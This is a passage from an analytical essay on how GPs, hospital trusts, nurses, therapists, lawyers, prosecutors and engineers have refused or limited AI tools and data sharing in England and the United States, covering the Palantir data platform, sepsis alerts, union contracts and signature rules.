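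#### GPs who thought it pointless or harmful

Pulse's *GPC chair urges practices to take part in ‘unifying’ data sharing* quotes the health department calling the action "a data audit, which will help inform future discussions". Many GPs were just as dismissive. A columnist who writes as Tony Copperfield mocked the template letter, in which practices threatened to leave agreements they also said they could not identify. In *Collective action or collective sigh of despair?*, Copperfield expected the average integrated care board not to reply and thought the worst result might be a gap in somebody's statistics.

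Others thought the refusal could do damage. James Boorer, commenting on Pulse's report, feared that practices would look like bad partners just as the NHS was setting up neighbourhood services that GPs might want to lead. He would have preferred to limit the number of patients each doctor sees in a day. Edoardo Cervoni, another GP, objected to "weaponising data governance as a surrogate battlefield for contractual frustration". He argued that if some agreements were unlawful, GPs should challenge them for that reason.

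David Church, who supported the action, replied that it is hard to find a form of industrial action that hurts the employer without inconveniencing the public. Withholding data has that advantage over closing a surgery, but the government could ignore the action for months because few voters would notice a delay in health-service planning.

Practices also worried about their own legal position, because a data controller that admits it does not understand its agreements may be admitting to a breach of data-protection law. Several local medical committees (LMCs), the statutory bodies that represent GPs in each area, therefore rewrote the letter (Pulse, *GPs advised to use ‘tweaked’ versions of BMA letter to notify ICBs*). The version for Berkshire, Buckinghamshire and Oxfordshire said only that practices intended "to reconsider participation" in discretionary sharing. SSLMCs (2026), the committees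 for Surrey and Sussex, reported that the BMA's lawyers and an outside barrister had reviewed the action and did not think it breached the contract.

#### How many practices took part

The BMA has not published a count, but in early July it said that "thousands of practices" had sent both the first letter and a follow-up, according to Cambs LMC's *LMC Update* (2026). England has more than 6,000 practices, so that could mean anywhere from about a third of them to nearly all.

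A practice that sent two letters may not have withheld any data. Pye (2026), in *Extra £50 per patient would 'regain' ground lost to inflation*, described practices as no longer sharing data under these agreements, but the BMA's *GP collective action* (2026) reported only that practices had stopped signing new voluntary agreements and had been reviewing the old ones. NW LMCs' *GP collective action* (2026) reported that many ICBs sent back stock replies, and that the BMA wrote its second template to answer them. It is not known how many existing data flows stopped.

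The 2024 action on GP Connect was much simpler because practices could switch off a function in minutes and know that it was off. In 2026, they had to ask another body what they had signed, wait for an answer, and judge each agreement separately.

#### What changed

The contract had not changed by early December. The government made one concession in April, when NHS England backed away from a target for diverting one in four GP referrals to specialists through an advice service. That happened during talks the week before the data action began, so at most the threat of action contributed.

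Ministers and NHS England had also warned that they would not negotiate a new long-term contract if the BMA took action. By calling it an audit, the health department could keep negotiating. In June the BMA also asked practices to switch off software that recommends cheaper drugs, and in July it asked them to decline new arrangements for taking over specialists' prescribing unless they were properly funded. After a change of political leadership, the committee held back from escalating so that its new officers could meet the new ministers, according to the BMA's *GPs in England urge practices and patients to back campaign*. It re-entered negotiations in September and postponed further steps.

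On 4 December, the BMA said the talks had made too little progress and asked practices to take additional actions by 7 January 2027 (*Campaigning on the future of General Practice*, 2026). The change of ministers explains the return to talks at least as well as the data action does, and by then the BMA was also applying pressure over prescribing and specialists' work.

The BMA has also promoted as a success an earlier local dispute in Leicester, Leicestershire and Rutland, where the LMC organised practices to stop sharing certain data (Cambs LMC listed the case study in May). If the claim is right, one likely reason is that a single ICB could settle with practices there directly. In 2026, the ICBs received the letters, but only the government could change the contract.

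### GP data on local versions of the Federated Data Platform

Some GP records may have reached the Federated Data Platform while practices were still asking where their data went. Palantir supplies the platform, which combines NHS data for planning and running services. It has a national version and separate versions for integrated care boards and hospital trusts, according to NHS England's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*. NHS England had said that GP data would not go into the national version, and would go into local versions only if practices allowed this in their data-sharing agreements.

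Medact, however, reported that analysts at some ICBs said their managers were instructing them to load GP data onto the local platform without asking practices for explicit consent. Older agreements made this possible because they set out what the ICB could do with the data but not which software it could use. Medact said South Yorkshire ICB had stated that it did not intend to tell practices or patients about its plan to store GP data on the platform.

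The analysts are anonymous and Medact is a campaigning charity, so the scale is hard to judge. On 1 July 2026, the BMA wrote to every ICB asking what GP data it had put on the platform and under which agreements. Public answers suggest large differences between areas:

- **Bristol, North Somerset and South Gloucestershire:** the ICB said that none of its GP data was on the platform, in a reply to a freedom-of-information request (BNSSG ICB's *Federated Data Platform GP Data Flows* (2026)).
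- **Norfolk and Suffolk:** the ICB was using the platform only for combined figures on pressure across local services, according to NHS Norfolk and Suffolk ICB.
- **London:** no practice had signed up to a local version by August 2026, though a few pilot practices elsewhere in England had, according to Londonwide LMCs' *Federated Data Platform and patient queries* (2026).
- **One unnamed ICB:** NHS England said it had helped this ICB to link GP records, with identities replaced by codes, to national data.

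Kavitha Saravanakumar, interim chief information officer of North West London ICB, said the board had not really worked with GPs on the platform because practices, advised by their LMCs, were "not comfortable" with its privacy protections, according to Pulse's *GPs ‘not comfortable’ providing patient data to Palantir-led FDP, says ICB*. William Monaghan, who runs information technology for hospitals in Leicester and Northamptonshire, replied that the platform's staff were the most cautious he had worked with. He thought the NHS was missing a chance to improve care.

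Patients have also pressed GPs to refuse. Just Treatment's *NHS patients urge GPs to prevent sharing of data with Palantir's platform* (2026) describes a campaign in which the group gave patients a letter to send to their practice. In London, however, the LMCs had already discouraged participation, so the letters mostly reinforced a decision that doctors had made.

A practice that wants to keep its records off the platform has to say so in writing. Medact suggests a clause that bars anyone from storing, processing or analysing the practice's data on any version of the platform, and another that requires written agreement before the ICB changes the software or the purpose. The second clause is probably more useful because it would also cover systems not yet built.

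### What refusal costs research

The BMA argues that secondary uses are not essential to anyone's immediate care, so stopping them puts no patient at immediate risk. This is mostly true, but research helps people later, and those harmed when a study never takes place can't be identified.

GP records are valuable because they cover nearly everyone in England over many years. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a government service, collects de-identified records from practices that volunteer. In 2004, epidemiologists used its predecessor to compare 1,294 people who had autism or a related condition with 4,469 people who did not. They found no sign that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had raised the risk. Parents were refusing the vaccine at the time because of a since-retracted 1998 paper. Few other sources could have answered the question as quickly.

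AI researchers use the same service. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) drew on its records and on those of Stanford's hospitals in California. If English practices stopped contributing, such researchers could continue with American data, but the resulting models might be less accurate for English patients.

When nobody overrides GP practices, they can withhold records from researchers even if patients have agreed to share them. All 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers agreed to let researchers use their health records, but for years the project had GP data for fewer than half of them. This was partly because each practice, as data controller, had to be satisfied that releasing the records was lawful. In October 2024, Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said that NHS England would take over responsibility for sharing data on patients who had explicitly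 consented to a study.

Refusals can also distort research without stopping it. Tower Hamlets has one of the largest Bangladeshi communities in England. If its 36 practices had stayed out of the 2021 collection while others joined, researchers would have learned less about the health of a group they already tend to neglect.

A group planning a refusal could reduce these drawbacks by naming an acceptable alternative, such as OpenSAFELY. Early in the pandemic, this system let researchers study the risk of dying from Covid-19 among 17 million adults without receiving a copy of their records. Researchers submit code, the system runs it where the records are stored, and only summary results come out. Anyone can see which analyses have been run. GPs' representatives have supported this approach, which suggests that many doctors object to losing control of the data rather than to research.

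No one seems to have measured how much the 2026 action has harmed research. The harm is probably small so far, because practices mainly declined new agreements, but it would grow if they ended existing ones.

### The Health Bill and the Single Patient Record

The government plans to change who controls the records. The Health Bill, introduced in May 2026, would create a Single Patient Record that combines everyone's GP, hospital, mental health and social care information. Ali describes this as a shift in control from clinicians to politicians, and Bramall said the government wanted to take over practices' responsibilities as data controllers. Ministers had announced plans for a single record in 2024, so the bill was not a response to the 2026 data action. But after care.data and the 2021 collection, they had good reason to want a system that thousands of separate practices could not delay.

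The bill is not yet law. It was due to complete its House of Commons stages on 7 and 8 September, according to the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026), and had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by late October, according to a later Health Foundation briefing. On 1 December, PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) argued for additions to the bill, including stronger patient rights and open technical standards.

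The clinical case for a single record is strong. An emergency doctor treating an unconscious patient may have no access to the patient's list of drugs. Ali, who criticises the change in control, accepts that a unified record "can be invaluable" for direct care. Patients could also see their whole history in one place.

The argument for moving control is more contested. Small practices often lack the staff to judge complicated data agreements. The BMA's template letter supports this point, since in it practices said that getting an up-to-date list of their own agreements had been "a challenge". Ministers, unlike GP partners, also answer to voters. A practice that blocks a national programme decides for its patients, some of whom may want their data used.

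However, separate controllers make it harder for one government to put the records to a new use. Ali cites a report that the head of Palantir's British business said the company would accept the use of health data for mass deportations if voters had clearly backed a Reform UK government to do it. Today, a minister who wanted GP records for that purpose would have to issue a legal notice and deal with thousands of practices that might resist, as some did in 2021. If a single record were under central control, the main protection would be whatever limits Parliament had written into the law.

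The BMA has asked for one such protection, which would let patients see in the NHS App who has opened their record and why. It also remains concerned about the security of the data (BMA (2026)). DHSC has meanwhile commissioned the *National GP Engagement Programme*, which offers GPs a survey, online events and workshops on how the NHS should use patient data. GPs can influence the plans this way, but they would be giving advice rather than consent.

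If the bill passes in this form, practices could no longer keep a programme out of the central record by refusing to sign an agreement. Patients' opt-outs would matter more, if the law preserves them. Doctors would still decide what to write down, and some might leave out sensitive details that a patient did not want shared widely. That would protect the patient's privacy but make the record less useful to the next doctor who treats them.

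## Refusing to use: hospitals, doctors and nurses

GP practices can withhold records before anyone uses them to build a system. Hospital staff usually encounter a system only after someone else has bought it, but they still have four ways to refuse it.

| Way of refusing | Who decides | What it needs | How the other side tends to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adopting the system | The hospital's management | No legal duty to use it, and tools that already do the job | Writes it into planning guidance and counts sign-ups as success |
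| Overriding its output | One clinician, one patient at a time | Authority to disagree, time to check, and protection from discipline | Asks for a doctor's approval or a written reason |
| Bargaining over it | A union | Recognition, information about the system, and usually a wider dispute | Offers consultation but resists a veto |
| Pressing the buyer to cancel | Whoever signed the contract | Allies, and a date when leaving is cheap | Says that leaving now would disrupt care |

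The NHS Federated Data Platform has faced the first and last of these on a large scale. American nurses have relied more on overriding and bargaining.

### How hospitals could decline the platform

In November 2023, NHS England awarded the platform to a consortium led by Palantir, under a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. The software sits on top of a hospital's existing systems and shows their data together. Someone scheduling an operation can then see the patient's needs and the free operating theatres in one place. Each NHS trust, the type of body that runs hospitals, is the data controller for its own version, as Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*

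Trusts could decline because no law or order required them to take part. In January 2026, a health minister told Parliament that the platform "has not been formally mandated", according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2026). But in its planning guidance, NHS England expected every hospital, community and mental health provider to be using the platform's core products by 2028–29, and trusts also received a memorandum of understanding to sign.

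In March 2026, a coalition that included Amnesty International, Privacy International and a technology workers' union emailed NHS trusts and asked them to block Palantir's software, according to pharmaphorum's *NHS hospitals 'should resist Palantir software rollout'*. The BMJ's *Coalition urges NHS organisations to refuse to use controversial tech giant’s software* (2026) described this as a call to "disobey an NHS directive", which made refusing sound riskier than it was. Medact's *Palantir Briefing March 2026* (2026), written for trust boards, correctly pointed out that trusts were free to refuse.

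### Which trusts declined, and why

*Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on trusts' answers to more than 100 freedom-of-information requests by Medact. University Hospitals of North Midlands gave one of the plainest refusals: "We do not intend to roll it out in the future." Nottingham University Hospitals had agreed no timetable, Mersey Care had "not yet gone live", and Epsom and St Helier was not using the platform "at the moment", so some of these trusts may be late rather than refusing.

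The best account of the reasons comes from Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analytics for the NHS in Greater Manchester and represents a network of senior NHS data staff. He told MPs in June that some trusts and integrated care boards (ICBs) already had what the platform offered, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that Greater Manchester's own system could match anything the platform did for an ICB, and that it also held GP and social-care data. He added that nobody had properly established what the platform would cost each organisation locally, so adopting it might commit a trust to unforeseeable bills.

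According to Corporate Watch, which campaigns against Palantir's role, other trusts described the software as a step backwards from their existing systems. Ethics and politics may have mattered too. Marsden (2026) noted in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* that officials had warned that Palantir's reputation would affect uptake.

Most of these were decisions by managers about whether a product was worth having, not collective refusals by a profession. They lasted because the trusts had working alternatives. A board can defend "our system is better" to NHS England more easily than an objection to Palantir's military customers, so doctors who want their hospital to decline a product would benefit from finding out what it would replace.

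### How many hospitals use it

The published figures differ widely because they count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Number of trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Watch, from earlier freedom-of-information requests | Actively using the platform and its products | 34 |
| Health minister, June 2026 | Signed up | 170 |
| Health minister, June 2026 | Live | 139 |
| NHS England, November 2026 | Live | 142 |
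| NHS England, November 2026 | Reporting benefits | 137 |
| Medact, November 2026 | Listed as benefiting, but not live or using none of its applications | 29 |

Torbay and South Devon told Medact that it was "not currently operationally using" the platform, but NHS England counted it as live because the systems for submitting data were in place. NHS England has said that its list includes trusts that use the tools only for back-office data work. Stanciuc reported in *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list* (2026) that NHS England later deleted the list.

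Use has grown since the early rollout, and most trusts have now signed up. But signing up requires little of a trust, so the number of wards that use the software each day would be a better measure of this refusal. Neither side has published that figure.

### Doctors' organisations and NHS analysts

Delegates at the British Medical Association's 2025 conference voted to oppose Palantir's involvement in the platform. That summer Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, accused doctors of choosing "ideology over patient interest", according to a press report reposted by Salisbury CND (*MP rejects Palantir’s claims that criticism of NHS England deal*). A smaller group, the Doctors' Association UK, joined a campaign for the contract to end in 2027 (Dean, 2026, *Doctors call for Palantir NHS contract to end*).

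The medical royal colleges, which set standards for each specialty, have been more cautious. Their joint academy welcomed the platform in 2023 as an "exciting development". In November 2026 the open letter *Protect Our Patients from Palantir* (2026) asked the academy to oppose working with the company. It has drawn 234 signatures. The letter cites as an example the Royal College of Nursing's decision to cut ties with an Israeli drug company, but that decision did not concern the platform.

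The people who would have to make the platform work have also organised. In May 2026, NHS Analysts Together launched an open letter that any NHS data or digital worker could sign, by name or anonymously. openDemocracy's *We're NHS analysts organising together against Palantir. Here's why* (2026) sets out the group's concerns, including patient trust, staff wellbeing, data quality and the long-term health of the NHS's own data systems. Anonymous signing lowers the risk for people unwilling to sign first, but makes it harder for colleagues to see who has joined.

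Analysts don't need a licence, but they are scarce. Hennessy told MPs that the NHS had lost skilled data staff to redundancy, and Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, said the health service had long lacked such people. Analysts who jointly refused to connect a trust's data could therefore delay a rollout. But the trust might then ask Palantir's engineers to do more, and Hennessy thought the shortage had already made the NHS too reliant on its suppliers' staff. So far the analysts have published a letter but have not announced that they will stop any work.

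### Whether the platform helps patients

If the platform works, hospitals that decline it may be keeping patients waiting. NHS England said that using it reduced discharge delays for long-stay patients by 15%. The Health Foundation compared trusts and found "no meaningful difference" in discharge delays (Childs, 2026, *Hospitals See ‘No Notable Improvement’ After Using Palantir Tool*). The findings may differ partly because NHS England's analysis covered only long stays. In August, NHS data indicated that delays had fallen by up to 28% (Koopman, 2026, *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal*).

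The underlying records are also unreliable. Novara Media's *Data Showing Palantir’s Positive Impact on NHS Riddled With Errors* (2026) reports that the Financial Times found irregularities in discharge data at 42% of hospital trusts, and that the statistics regulator intervened.

Palantir says that trusts using its software have recorded 117,000 additional operations. Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the contract, found that about 30% of hospitals using the scheduling tools were carrying out fewer procedures than before (Adshead, 2026, *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove*). Both figures compare hospitals before and after adoption, so they don't separate the software's effect from that of strikes, new staff or extra funding, which could have raised or lowered the number of operations.

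The length of a waiting list is a particularly poor measure. Hennessy explained that digital tools quickly find people who have died, have already had treatment or no longer need it. Removing them shortens the list, but the people left on it may wait just as long.

Ministers once told MPs that the platform could deliver up to £2.4 billion of benefit. The government's infrastructure authority now expects £808 million of benefit at a cost of £1.1 billion, according to *Palantir and the NHS*, a page by EveryDoctor, a doctors' group that opposes the contract. An independent evaluation led by Imperial College London will not deliver its final report until 2029.

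The most believable finding is Hennessy's, from a survey of his network. Organisations that had relied on spreadsheets and written records were gaining from the platform, while better-equipped ones gained little. Refusing it therefore does almost no harm to patients in Greater Manchester, but it could do more harm at a hospital that still plans its beds on a whiteboard. Campaigners who ask every trust to refuse overlook that difference.

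### The decision to extend to 2029

The first term of Palantir's contract ends in March 2027. The contract would have ended then unless the government extended it, although campaigners spoke of a "break clause". NHS England had to give notice by December 2026 if it wanted to leave.

Two parliamentary committees recommended leaving the NHS deal with Palantir. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the company's growing presence in the public sector "an unacceptable point of weakness" (Constantin, 2026, *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*). The Health and Social Care Committee cited mistrust among the public and the medical profession, and weak evidence of benefit, according to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*. About 44,000 people also filed legal objections to the use of their data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS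 data platform*).

On 16 November, the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run until March 2029. A tender for its replacement will start in the second half of 2027 and should take about 18 months. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*), but did not say whether Palantir could bid. The campaigners did not get the exit they wanted, but they may have shortened the contract by up to two years, since the original terms allowed extensions until 2031.

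Lack of time is the best explanation for the extension. A government review concluded that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). Buying the platform the first time took more than 15 months. At that pace, the NHS would have had to start looking for a replacement by the end of 2025, a year before the notice deadline and several months before the coalition wrote to trusts. In June 2026, however, Hennessy thought there was still time if the NHS set common standards instead of buying another all-in-one product.

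The promise of a new tender has several causes. Frith's stated reason was that "we must avoid over-dependence" on any single technology. This was also the MPs' argument, and it would apply even to a supplier nobody disliked. Foxglove claims that without its campaign ministers would have "rubber-stamped this contract months ago" (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). Yet Palantir's chief lobbyist had told MPs that the extension was a "certainty", and the company welcomed the decision. The NHS would have needed a new tender by 2031 anyway.

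Professionals probably had most of their influence through Parliament. Hennessy's evidence and the trusts' reluctance gave MPs practical reasons to doubt the platform, and doctors' mistrust was one of the health committee's grounds. Patients' behaviour mattered too. Stanciuc's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (2026) reports that Frith told MPs in September that mistrust of Palantir was leading people to opt out of data sharing, and that about 60,000 more had done so in four months. Professional opposition seems to have contributed, but dependence on one supplier looks like the largest single cause.

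The campaign has since gone back to the hospitals. Its coalition now asks trusts and ICBs to stop using the platform or expanding their use of it, according to DAUK's *Palantir* (2026). That could affect the tender, because the organisations that build most on Palantir's tools will find it hardest to leave in 2029.

### Overriding a system at the bedside

A nurse or doctor whose hospital has adopted a tool can still disagree with it about a particular patient. In 2023 Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the Wall Street Journal about an alert warning that her patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She thought the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. The hospital's rules let her override it only with a doctor's approval, and she could face discipline if she was wrong.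 She took the blood sample the protocol called for, and the patient turned out not to have sepsis.

She had good reason to be sceptical. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model, made by the health-records company Epic, on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. About 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 180 of every 1,000 stays but caught only about 22 of the 66 cases. Staff who followed every alert would have checked roughly eight patients for each case of sepsis they found.

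Ignoring a good alert can be worse. Kaiser Permanente, a large American hospital and insurance group, uses a program that estimates which patients are about to deteriorate. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied its introduction at 19 Kaiser hospitals. Among patients whose scores were high enough to trigger an alert, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower where the program was running, after adjustment for other differences. The program depends on specially trained nurses, who watch the scores from a central office and use their judgement to decide when to call the ward.

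Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different sepsis alert at Johns Hopkins and affiliated hospitals. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and clinicians may respond more slowly to confusing cases that would have gone badly anyway. Still, a ward that agreed to ignore all sepsis alerts would be taking a serious risk with its patients.

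These results favour a right to override over a blanket refusal. Beebe's hospital instead required nurses to get permission to override a false alarm, but not to obey one. The results also suggest that nurses planning to refuse a tool together should first collect data on how often it is wrong on their own ward, how often staff override it, and what happened to those patients.

### Nurses' contracts and strikes

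American nurses have tried to write such rights into union contracts. The terms vary, but most do some of the following:

- require the hospital to tell the union before it introduces a system
- send disputes about technology to a joint committee
- state that technology may not replace a nurse's clinical judgement
- limit job cuts that result from it.

Hospitals can most easily agree to give notice and set up committees, because management still decides. Protection for clinical judgement is more useful on the ward. If a hospital disciplined a nurse for overriding an alert, the nurse could file a grievance, and an arbitrator could order the hospital to withdraw the punishment. No published arbitration ruling appears to have enforced such an AI clause yet. The strength of these clauses is still uncertain, because they are new and hospitals may settle such cases quietly.

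The largest strike to involve these demands began in New York on 12 January 2026, when nearly 15,000 nurses walked out at Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The main issues were staffing, health benefits and protection from violence, and AI was a smaller one. Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai settled in February, while those at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a first offer and stayed out for about six weeks. The settlements raised pay by about 12% over three years and included safeguards on AI.

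Because the nurses settled all their demands together, nobody can tell what the hospitals would have conceded on AI alone. But combining the demands made the strike legally safer, since the nurses were striking over working conditions and withholding all their work.

Kaiser has faced two disputes of this kind. In April 2024, members of the California Nurses Association protested outside its San Francisco hospital, saying that it was introducing untested AI. Kaiser replied that its tools did not make medical decisions. In March 2026, about 2,400 of its therapists and other mental-health staff in Northern California went on strike for a day, partly because they wanted a written promise that AI would not replace them. The evidence for Kaiser's deterioration alerts, which had been running for years by 2024, weakens the nurses' general complaint that its AI was untested. The therapists' demand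 concerned tools that Kaiser might adopt later, and its past results are less of a guide to those.

A union can bargain well only if it knows what the hospital has bought. The law may not help it find out, as the Michigan nurses learned when they asked for their hospital's contract with Google, so a clause requiring the hospital to disclose such contracts may be worth winning first.

### Laws that give clinicians the last word

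A law can protect clinicians who have no union. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified, licensed professional to deny insured care as medically unnecessary, so an algorithm cannot make that decision by itself. But the law binds insurers and does not protect a nurse who disagrees with her own hospital's software.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer, requiring makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the person overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse the output". The rule does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. When it does, the devices will have to let staff override the AI, but a hospital could still discourage them from doing so. Legislators can also weaken doctors' power to refuse by letting AI prescribe without them.

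### Illinois and AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois enacted a law restricting the use of AI in therapy, so therapists there did not need to refuse it themselves. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but may not let it "make independent therapeutic decisions" or talk to clients as a therapist would. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

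The Act made therapy a reserved act, which software may not legally perform. This has large advantages over a strike or a pledge, because it binds employers who would have replaced therapists who refused, and no therapist has to risk a job. In response, the makers of Ash, an AI therapy app, quickly stopped offering it in Illinois.

Supporters could point to real failures. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association decided to close its helpline soon after the helpline staff voted to unionize, and it directed people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. Within months it had to take Tessa offline because it was giving dieting advice to people with eating disorders.

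But the law also protects therapists' income, and it offers no way for a tool to earn approval by passing a test, though some might pass. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or a place on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, much more than in the waiting-list group. The trial was small, staff monitored the conversations for safety, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. But for someone who cannot find or afford a therapist, it may be the realistic alternative.

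The ban is also easy to get around legally. People in Illinois can still describe their problems to a general-purpose chatbot whose maker does not advertise it as therapy. Some people who would have used a purpose-built app with clinical safeguards will probably use one of these chatbots instead.

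## Refusing to sign: lawyers, engineers and the rules that require them

Illinois kept AI out of therapy by reserving the whole job for licensed people. Courts and engineering boards reserve only the signature. Any person or software may prepare a document, but it has no force until a licensed person signs it. Prescriptions work in much the same way. By refusing to sign, a professional can therefore stop AI-made work at the last step, even after everyone else has cooperated.

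### What a signature commits the signer to

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing made for a client. A judge must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer promptly corrects it. By filing the paper, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments have a proper basis and that the facts have, or will probably have, supporting evidence. A judge can punish a lawyer who did not make that inquiry.

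The rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers were responsible for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and they stood by it after the other side could not find the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He also wrote that getting help from a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper.

Engineers have a stricter rule. An engineer's seal shows that a licensed person was in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as active engagement "from conception to completion", so an engineer who only reviews finished drawings does not qualify.

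Engineers have a firmer rule to cite than lawyers when refusing to sign AI work. A lawyer can sign a complete AI draft after checking every citation, but an engineer should not seal a complete AI design, however carefully they check it.

| | Court filing | Engineering drawing | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer answers for | A reasonable inquiry into the law and facts | Control of the design throughout | A judgement that the drug suits the patient |
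| Can the signer check and approve finished AI work? | Yes | Not under NSPE's definition | Yes, in a Utah trial |
| Main way around the signer | People without a lawyer sign for themselves | Many states exempt in-house work | The state waives the rule |

Even if all lawyers refused to sign AI-written papers, they could not keep them out of court, because people without a lawyer can sign their own. Someone who is sued over a debt, for example, can have a chatbot write the defence and sign it personally. Companies generally need a lawyer to appear in federal court, so a refusal would affect them more.

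### The King County prosecutor's refusal

On 25 September 2024, the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, which prosecutes felonies in the Seattle area, told local police in a memo that it would not accept reports written with the help of AI. GeekWire obtained the memo, by chief deputy Daniel Clark, through a public-records request. The office's management made this decision, rather than its lawyers collectively, but it had the same effect as a refusal to sign because police cannot take a felony case to a different prosecutor.

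Police had asked Clark about ChatGPT and Draft One, a product that turns body-camera audio into a draft report. Clark thought using public chatbots would break the confidentiality rules for criminal-justice data. Draft One could meet those rules, but its maker, Axon, kept no copy of the drafts and no record of how many errors officers corrected. One otherwise excellent report had mentioned an officer who was never at the scene.

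Officers certify their reports under penalty of perjury. Clark expected officers working to a deadline to miss small errors like that one. If the mistake came out at trial, the officer would have no draft to prove that the software had made it. Prosecutors must also tell the defence about officers with a record of false statements, so they might have to disclose one missed error in the officer's later cases.

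Axon replied that it had designed Draft One to limit speculation and that an officer had to edit, review and approve every report. This did not answer Clark's main point, that officers would approve reports with mistakes in them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had called the refusal "a good development" (EFF 2024). In 2025 the EFF reported that an Axon manager had said the company deliberately discarded drafts to spare its customers and prosecutors disclosure problems.

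WASPC (2024), the state association of sheriffs and police chiefs, passed Clark's explanation on to its members a month after the memo. It is harder to tell whether officers obeyed. Before the memo, someone had complained that a Seattle police sergeant was using ChatGPT and other tools to write internal reports, and the sergeant admitted using AI. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) reports that the department had no AI policy and that its watchdog was still urging it to adopt one the following spring. Once an officer has edited an AI-written report, it looks like any other, so without saved drafts, prosecutors depend largely on officers to say how they wrote it.

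Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) described King County's office as the first in the country to announce such a refusal publicly. It is unclear how many offices followed, partly because a prosecutor can set the same rule without announcing it. Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One in 2024, but Techdirt reported that Anchorage did so because the software saved no time.

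Legislators have preferred disclosure to a ban. A 2025 Utah law requires police to disclose the use of AI in a report and the officer to certify that the report is accurate. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, goes further. Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers* explains that police must state on each report whether AI wrote any of it and keep the first draft, so that judges and defence lawyers can see which parts came from the software. The California law deals with Clark's complaint about missing drafts but does not make the drafts more accurate. It also gives prosecutors in the state less reason to refuse AI-drafted reports.

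### What engineering bodies say about sealing AI designs

Engineering bodies allow their members to use AI but hold them to the existing rule on responsible charge. They have not told members to refuse AI-made designs.

NSPE's ethics board analyzed an invented case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025). An environmental engineer used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but the plans only briefly. The client then found that dimensions did not line up and that safety features required by local rules were missing.

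The board accepted how the engineer had checked the report but objected that the engineer had put the client's information into an open AI tool without permission. It found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the plans. It compared the software to an intern, whose supervisor sets the limits of the task and questions the result before accepting it.

North Carolina's licensing board sets a harder test in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). An engineer who uses AI must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Engineers could still use ordinary calculation software to do this. But if AI starts to produce designs that no engineer could have worked out, a strict reading would forbid anyone in the state to seal them. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) holds that engineers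 are personally responsible for sign-off and cannot delegate that responsibility to a tool.

These rules give an individual engineer good grounds for refusing a particular design. Licensed engineers have no well-known collective refusal, over AI or anything else, like those of the anaesthesiologists or the family doctors. The closest famous case involved engineers whose signatures the law did not require.

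On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA wanted the company's recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah signed instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

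When McDonald refused to sign the Challenger launch recommendation, Thiokol could replace him the same evening because any senior manager's signature was enough. If the law had required the professional seal of an engineer in responsible charge, the company might have found nobody willing to provide it, since the engineers who knew the O-rings best agreed that the launch should not go ahead.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

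A state can waive the rule if it wants AI to do a reserved act. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can do this for one company at a time if the relevant licensing agency agrees. A waiver lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it twice.

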